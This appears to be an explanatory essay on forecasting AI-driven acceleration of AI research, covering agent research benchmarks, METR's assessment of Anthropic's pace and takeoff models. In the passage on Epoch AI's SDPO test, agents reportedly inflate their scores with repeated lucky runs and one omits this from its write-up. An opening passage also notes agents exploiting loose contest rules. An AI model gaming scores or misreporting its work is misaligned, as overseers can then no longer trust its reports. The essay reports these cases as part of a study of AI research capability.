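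Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used stricter rules because agents in earlier tests had exploited loose ones. Agents had to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to run its method eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand claims. An AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. These checks are practical for a small model, but a frontier training run takes too much compute to repeat eight times.

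Prime Intellect tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Fable 5 reduced the step count from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Opus 5 closed 54% of the gap, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or 8% of the gap, after a day.

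Most models proposed similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or attributed a crash to the idea when their own code had caused it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect is not confident that methods from this kind of contest would work in real model training.

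These results depend a good deal on the test. In a similar test by the company Intology, agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking agents to match a discovery that people had already made. The discovery was SDPO, a training technique from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a signal that the program failed. With SDPO, the model also receives feedback such as the error message, and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of its answer given that feedback. Training then moves the model towards these recalculated probabilities.

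*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper on SDPO, the technique used for comparison. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the techniques at equal training times and excluded the effect of repeated runs. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

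Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. People therefore had to check everything, even though the agents were working towards a clear numerical score.

Newer models also fell short, even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. So a model needs both to have a good idea and to persist with it when the first version does not work.

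This is one discovery, and researchers published it because it worked. A fairer comparison would also count the human projects that used as much compute and found nothing. An agent that matched SDPO's score also would not necessarily have found a generally better way to train models. *Denser ≠ Better* found that SDPO can speed up learning on the tasks a model trains on, but does not prevent the model from forgetting earlier skills and can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks.

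### When the agent must decide what counts as success

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and let them decide what would answer it, whereas Epoch AI told its agents which score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ too much from the old.

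For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional GPU time to produce a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents handled nearly all of the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only for problems such as a bug in the agent software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

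The research itself was poor. The reviewers gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped their ideas after small, weak tests. In the second project, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such alarm could exist. It kept to that conclusion even though it had more than 100 hours left.

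AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its credits in about two days but made many of the same mistakes.

If an AI reviewer can recognise good research, a company could use its verdicts as a training reward. This experiment cannot show whether an AI reviewer can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Conference review would also make a noisy reward. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would reject about half the papers accepted in the first.

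The experiment covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The original authors also spent months on their papers, though more time might not have helped the agents, which left much of their budget unused. Stronger models have come out since, so the experiment is better evidence about which skills agents lacked in mid-2026 than about how long they will lack them.

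### Research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench* describes it as multiplying the value of compute, because a researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment. If a test costs $50,000 and one idea in 20 works, each success costs $1 million on average. If better taste raises the success rate to one in five, the cost falls to $250,000, which is as useful as four times as much compute for experiments.

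Research taste is hard to reward because its results take a long time to appear. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations as a proxy, but citations also reflect fashion and the authors' fame, and they arrive only after the research is finished.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion instead. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident preferences after discussion, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

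Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of the resulting 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, despite being among the best models at other work. Agreement with the experts is also only a proxy for being right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Training a model on the experts' choices might teach it what safety researchers tend to prefer, including their mistakes.

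AI companies nevertheless report that their models make many research decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this from a fairly vague prompt, and that Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a UK government publication from November 2026, says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both accounts can be true if the few decisions people make are much larger than the many made by AI. A percentage of decisions measures taste only if it accounts for the importance of each decision.

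### How partial automation affects the pace

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. AI can improve the second, where results are easy to check, but not the first. Cunningham and colleagues express overall efficiency, A, as

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where the two terms on the right are the costs of the two processes. If each costs one unit, the total is 2. If AI makes the second process ten times cheaper, the total falls to 1.1, and overall efficiency rises by a factor of 2/1.1, or 1.8. Even if the second process became free, the first would still cost one unit, so efficiency could only double.

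The same arithmetic applies to the time that research takes when one stage must wait for another. The result depends heavily on how much of the original cost AI can reduce:

| Reduction in the cost of the checkable part | Overall gain if that part was 20% of the cost | If it was 50% | If it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 10-fold | 1.2× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 100-fold | 1.25× | 2.0× | 9.2× |
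| No limit | 1.25× | 2× | 10× |

Nobody has published a good estimate of this share. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* says that its authors do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If AI can improve 90% of the work, the failures in their experiment might matter little for years, but if it can improve only 20%, even eliminating the cost of that share would raise efficiency by only a quarter.

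Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. For example, suppose people improve both processes 1.5-fold a year, and AI then starts to improve the second one tenfold a year. If the two costs start out equal, overall efficiency grows 2.6-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Progress in the first year, measured in orders of magnitude, is 2.4 times as fast as before. By the third year it is almost back to its old pace, so extrapolating from the first year would badly overestimate it.

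The spurt ends because the second process soon accounts for little of the total cost. At first it makes up half, so making it 1% cheaper cuts the total by 0.5%. After its cost falls tenfold, it makes up only 9%, and making it another 1% cheaper cuts the total by 0.09%.

The formula holds the first process fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers who no longer have to write code can spend more time choosing experiments, and better models may eventually help them choose. If the first process became twice as efficient and the second ten times as efficient, overall efficiency would rise 3.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold, and a second spurt could follow.

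In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described the present obstacle in similar terms. Models can write far more code than a person, but this does not make researchers 100 times more productive, because the work still depends on areas where models have worse judgment or cannot check themselves well enough. Schulman expects each new model to catch up in some of these areas, but finds it hard to predict how many more rounds of improvement will be needed.

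An acceleration could also be lasting but narrow. The feedback loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, not at everything else that people would pay it to do. In a version of their model that separates these two kinds of ability, Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency can keep accelerating while broader abilities do not. This might happen if AI learned mainly from tasks that are easy to verify. Beren Millidge, another of Patel's guests, imagines AI becoming extremely good at everything that people turn into a benchmark or training environment, but remaining worse at real-world tasks. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

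The effect on a forecast depends on what it predicts. If the acceleration is narrow, the compute needed to reach a given loss could fall faster every year, as someone extrapolating from Go might expect, while top-expert-dominating AI remains far off.

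## Extrapolating the acceleration measured inside AI companies

Since 2026, forecasters have been able to extrapolate from the early stages of automated AI research itself, a much closer comparison than Go or mathematics. AI systems already do a good deal of the work at the largest AI companies, so forecasters can measure how much faster those companies now progress. The most detailed measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind that conclusion.

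### METR's access to Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes.

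METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline requests and redact anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have helped settle several disputes about past rates. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

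METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The headline estimate compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

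### How to compute a slope ratio

The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation works roughly like this:

1. Give each model a score on the index.
2. Date each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that unreleased models fit on the same timeline.
3. Choose a date when the trend may have changed, in this case October 2025.
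4. Fit a straight line to the scores on each side of that date.
5. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The later line rises by about 29 points a year, so METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier slope of about 15 points a year. The ratio's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the design of the index.

An error in the score of a model near the break changes both slopes. Suppose the index scored Anthropic's models four points too low in October 2025. Correcting this raises the gain over the 19-month baseline from about 24 points to 28, and lowers the gain over the following year from 29 to 25. If we draw each line from its first point to its last, the ratio of the slopes falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Fitting lines to many models reduces the effect of an error in one model's score, but not of an error that affects a whole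 generation of models.

When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio is only 1.4. One of METR's two explanations is such an error. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the larger sample understates Anthropic's progress.

The estimated acceleration also depends on where the break is placed. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic calculated that its pace had risen 1.86-fold if the break was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it was at Opus 4.6, which had been out for only two months. The months after the later break contained little besides one very good model, which is the same problem as with AlphaZero and OpenAI Five.

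That model may also have been a one-off jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper line after it. In that version the slope rises 1.63-fold, or 1.69-fold if the slope changes ten weeks later. METR argues against a jump with no lasting change in slope, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope also fits quite well. Unlike a jump, which adds to a forecast once, a steeper slope adds more every year.

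The ECI's scale also adds uncertainty. The post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The ECI assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as a model's ability increases relative to a test's difficulty. On such a curve, going from 98% to 99% on a test counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the ECI's benchmarks that small differences near the top strongly affect the slope. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

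| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers included | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 to 1.69 |
| Anthropic in April 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic in April 2026, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

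METR found that most of the alternatives between 1.1 and 2.9 fit the data about equally well. The public data therefore support some acceleration much better than they support a doubling. METR's confidence in the doubling comes partly from evidence that outsiders cannot check.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

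The interviews give mixed evidence about AI's role in the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the details.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist raises a more general objection. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the result of the same advance, adopted later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration,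 because the agents were not yet good enough. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

This explanation fits the timing well. AI assistance should affect the index with a delay, because researchers need time to adapt to a new tool and better pretraining methods take months to reach a finished model. AI assistance would have had to be very useful by mid-2025 to change the trend in October.

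METR partly agrees about late 2025, but its account relies on a convenient coincidence. If the pace has been roughly constant since October 2025, and AI explains little of it at the start and most of it at the end, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if scaling up reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost. Alternatively, the pace may have kept rising through 2026, which fitting a single straight line would hide. dprkay suspects this, and guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of the year and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

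### What the companies count

AI companies also publish figures about their own use of AI. Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how useful employees find it, not how fast models improve.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development done with only broad human oversight | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Work handed to AI, whatever its importance |
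| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Quantity of code |
| AI use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile | $7,500 a day by mid-August 2026 | Spending |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4-fold productivity gain | Employees' opinions of their own work |
| Anthropic polls on Slack, October 2026 | 12-fold productivity gain | The same, from employees who chose to vote |

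Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Other curves give quite different dates. A straight line through the figures for March (1%) and August (26%) reaches 50% in January 2027, and a logistic curve reaches it in October 2026. The last few per cent may also be much harder to automate than the first 26, since companies hand over the easiest work first.

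OpenAI's spending figure, which dprkay read off a graph the company published, doubled between 10 July and 15 August. If it kept doubling every 36 days for another year, the same researcher would use more than $8 million of AI a day. dprkay guesses that the true cost might be a tenth of the listed price, which would allow only a few more doublings. The figure is useful mainly as a measure of research effort. If spending on AI labour rises much faster than the pace of progress, the returns to that labour are falling.

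Surveys measure something closer to labour uplift, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The AI Futures Project compares the fourfold figure from Anthropic's April survey with a METR study that measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 among software developers. METR thought its result was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Writing for Redwood Research in April, Greenblatt gave a best guess of 1.55. METR (2026) also criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse response options. In that survey, Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no.

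The October figure of 12 comes from emoji votes on Slack, which METR treats as very loose evidence. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a 12-fold labour uplift would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms previously accounted for two thirds of all progress, overall progress would be 2.6 times as fast. That is above METR's central estimate but within its range, so the polls conflict with a doubling less than they seem to.

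Anthropic also publishes a direct estimate of its speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August put it at less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026).

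It is hard to say which way a company's interests would bias such figures. A company about to sell shares benefits from reporting fast progress, while one with a safety threshold at twofold progress benefits from reporting a figure just below it. In this case, the outside estimate was higher than the company's public one.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, whereas the company wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

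A simple model (not Cotra's own) makes it easier to see what “within a year” requires. Let Y be the progress made since October 2026, in years of progress at the old pace. Let s be the current speed-up, and let D be the amount of progress that doubles the pace again:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = s \times 2^{Y/D}$$

The table gives the number of years needed to make ten old-pace years of progress:

| Speed-up now (s) | Pace stays constant | Doubles every 4 years' worth | Every 2 years' worth | Every 1 year's worth |
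|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace, and its pace roughly doubled. If D and s are both 2, ten years of progress at the old pace would take 1.4 years, ending in early 2028. Finishing within a year would require faster compounding or a higher starting pace. The choice of ten years is also arbitrary, since nobody knows how much progress separates today's models from superintelligence.

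The assumption about compounding matters more than the starting pace, but METR's main analysis provides little evidence for it because the analysis fits two straight lines, which can show only one change of pace. The strongest public hint of continuing acceleration is that estimates have risen with newer models. Mowshowitz cites figures of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from Anthropic's earlier reports on its models, and METR's later estimate was 1.9. But these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

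The next year should be more informative. A constant twofold pace would add about 31 points to the AECI by October 2027. The gain would be about 38 points if the pace doubles with every four years' worth of progress, and about 52 if it doubles with every two years' worth. Given the width of METR's interval, a gain of 38 would be hard to distinguish from 31, but a gain of 52 should be distinguishable.

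Compounding is also less likely if a company cannot buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues derived that, on fixed compute, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Staff estimates of labour uplift rose from 4 in April to 12 in October, while the AECI should have gained about 14 or 15 points. That is roughly 8% more labour per point, or 4% more research effort if labour supplies half of it. Even the employees' very high estimates therefore fall well short of the threshold, although the survey and the polls are not really comparable. If returns to research (r) are 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 7%, which is still above 4%.

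In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate its own research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models produce more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

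The first link now looks much stronger to him, but the second looks only slightly stronger, because a doubling of progress rules out a severe shortage of experiment compute now but not later. The earlier formula for the ceiling on research effort gives a rough idea of how much the doubling rules out. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, and algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, AI has made algorithms improve about 2.2 times as fast. With equal weights for labour and compute, that would be impossible if σ, the elasticity of substitution, were below about 0.5. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation rules out only values of σ below about 0.3. Neither result rules out a ceiling that a company would reach after another few doublings of effort.

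Davidson also points out that doubting AI's role does not make the evidence irrelevant. If AI did not cause the faster progress, then ordinary research effort produced more than he had expected, which strengthens the third link. Someone who accepts that progress has sped up should therefore become more confident in at least one part of the loop. (An advance that only works once, such as the first large use of reinforcement learning, would strengthen it much less.)

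*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described “signs of life”.

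### Compared with games and efficiency data

The main advantage of measuring the pace of research at Anthropic is that forecasters don't have to guess how a result from another activity transfers to AI research. The measured pace already includes delays that Go lacked, such as expensive experiments and long training runs. It also includes AI's contribution to the research, which is mostly missing from the older data on algorithmic efficiency.

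The result surprised forecasters, which suggests that it added information. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A true speed-up near 1.9 would be well above that range, while one near 1.3 would be close to the top of it.

But the faster trend has lasted only about a year, and it comes from one company. Counting each new Anthropic model as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence, since the models share staff, methods and often a pretrained model. The AECI also measures only abilities that can be scored, so it could rise twice as fast while research taste improved no faster than before.

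As with the historical rates, extending the trend assumes that research effort keeps growing. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring as a cause of the acceleration.

Extrapolating from one company to the whole industry requires care, because the industry's growth can accelerate even if no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

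OpenAI would be the most useful second case. It already had its speed-up from reasoning models in 2024, and its researchers now use coding agents heavily. If AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's trend should bend upwards a second time. If the trend stays straight despite comparable use of AI, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely.

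## Combining the classes into a forecast and scoring it

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Patel brought the two together in late November and found they agreed on more than he had expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Forecasters usually draw on several past records, and much of the disagreement among forecasters comes from how much weight they give each one.

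### How AI 2027 estimated the pace

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) worked out the pace by estimating how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next on their own, with no new chips, and how many times faster software would improve with AI's help.

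The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which matches the best engineer at a company while working 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human is twice as large, on a log scale, as the best human's lead over the company's median researcher. Superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

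| Stretch | People alone (median and 80% interval) | Speed-up at the start | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5× | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25× | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× | 0.16 years |

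The speed-up at superintelligence is 2,000. If the speed-up rises exponentially from m₀ to m₁ over a stretch that would take people H years, the calendar time is

$$T = \frac{H}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}\left(\frac{1}{m_0} - \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

For the second row, H is 19 and the speed-up rises from 25 to 250, so T is 0.30 years, the same as the simulated median. The whole path takes about a year, but the interval for reaching superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

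Few of these numbers come from a record of similar cases. The 25-fold speed-up starts with researchers who think 30 times as fast but have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. After informal polls on Twitter and Slack, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this scarcity would cut output per hour of thinking to 22%, which leaves a factor of about 7. They multiplied by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. The 2.5 comes from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A deduction for how similar AI copies are to each other brings the total to 26. They also multiplied separate guesses about each source of speed-up, which gave 417, but set that result aside as too high.

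The 19 years depend on an assumption about returns to research. People are assumed to have done 10 years' worth of research when AI matches a median researcher, and to need 5 more years to reach the superhuman one. Those 5 years raise the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next stretch is twice as long on a log scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 to about 34 years. If the first stretch took 10 years instead of 5, the next would take 60 years instead of 19.

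Kokotajlo and Lifland use past cases in one place. If the missing research skills turn out to need new science, they expect people to take 2 to 15 years to develop them, because game-playing AI took about a decade, by their count, to get from AlphaGo to a later system called EfficientZero.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One of their models extended METR's time horizon. The other started from the date when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of scored research-engineering tasks, and added the months needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. Lifland's medians from the two models were 2027 and 2028, but his overall forecast was 2030 because he allowed for things the models left out. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave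 2033.

The gaps explain much of this spread. Jurkovic expected AI to need 3 months of progress, at the 2024 rate, to learn to work without tests supplied by others. Lifland expected 6 months and FutureSearch 18. So the professional forecasters relied less on scored tasks as a guide to unscored ones. The dispute over verifiable rewards is about the same question.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

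The group has since moved its dates later, then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster progress on METR's time horizon.

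In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to date the Automated Coder: the leading company's revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up its programmers). They preferred uplift, because nobody knows what time horizon or revenue full automation would correspond to. The simple version extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20:

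$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That points to May 2028. If today's uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030. If it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date would be September 2027. Even with the trend fixed, the starting value moves the date by more than two years.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecast again within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a log scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Before then, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of them. Now all of them expected one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35% to 65% chance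 of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| The recent pace of progress in research taste, as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point, using employees' reports | December 2027 |
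| The same, assuming no useful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if a software feedback loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| Runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date needs the most caution because it comes from keeping only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability. The remaining histories tend to have extreme settings, such as AI that already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining histories may match the data for the wrong reasons.

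### Forecasters who rely on other records

Patel bases much of his forecast on AI's record in mathematics. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The mathematical record supports the first claim better than the second. For the second, Patel also cites METR's assessment and figures on AI use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

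Erdil doubts the feedback loop itself. He says an explosion requires AI systems to keep getting more out of a fixed pool of chips and real-world data over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks the evidence doesn't justify high confidence that they can. This fits the inconclusive results of his own work on returns to research effort. His median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a lot. He relies more on the recent acceleration inside AI companies.

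Multiplying two probabilities makes the source of the disagreement clearer. If the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 is 75%, and the chance of a large acceleration afterwards, if that happens, is also 75%, the chance of both is 56%. Someone who accepts the first number but gives only 27% for the second gets 20% for both. These figures are invented, but they show that two people could agree entirely about what coding agents will do next year and still disagree as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo do.

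Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He stresses that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. If his measure of strength is comparable to Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the loop is at 0.1 to 0.2 of the required level, compared with their rough estimate of 0.56. Both estimates use much the same idea of returns to research, so they differ largely because of their inputs.

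Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding at Anthropic six weeks later weakens that point, but not his claim about the loop. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

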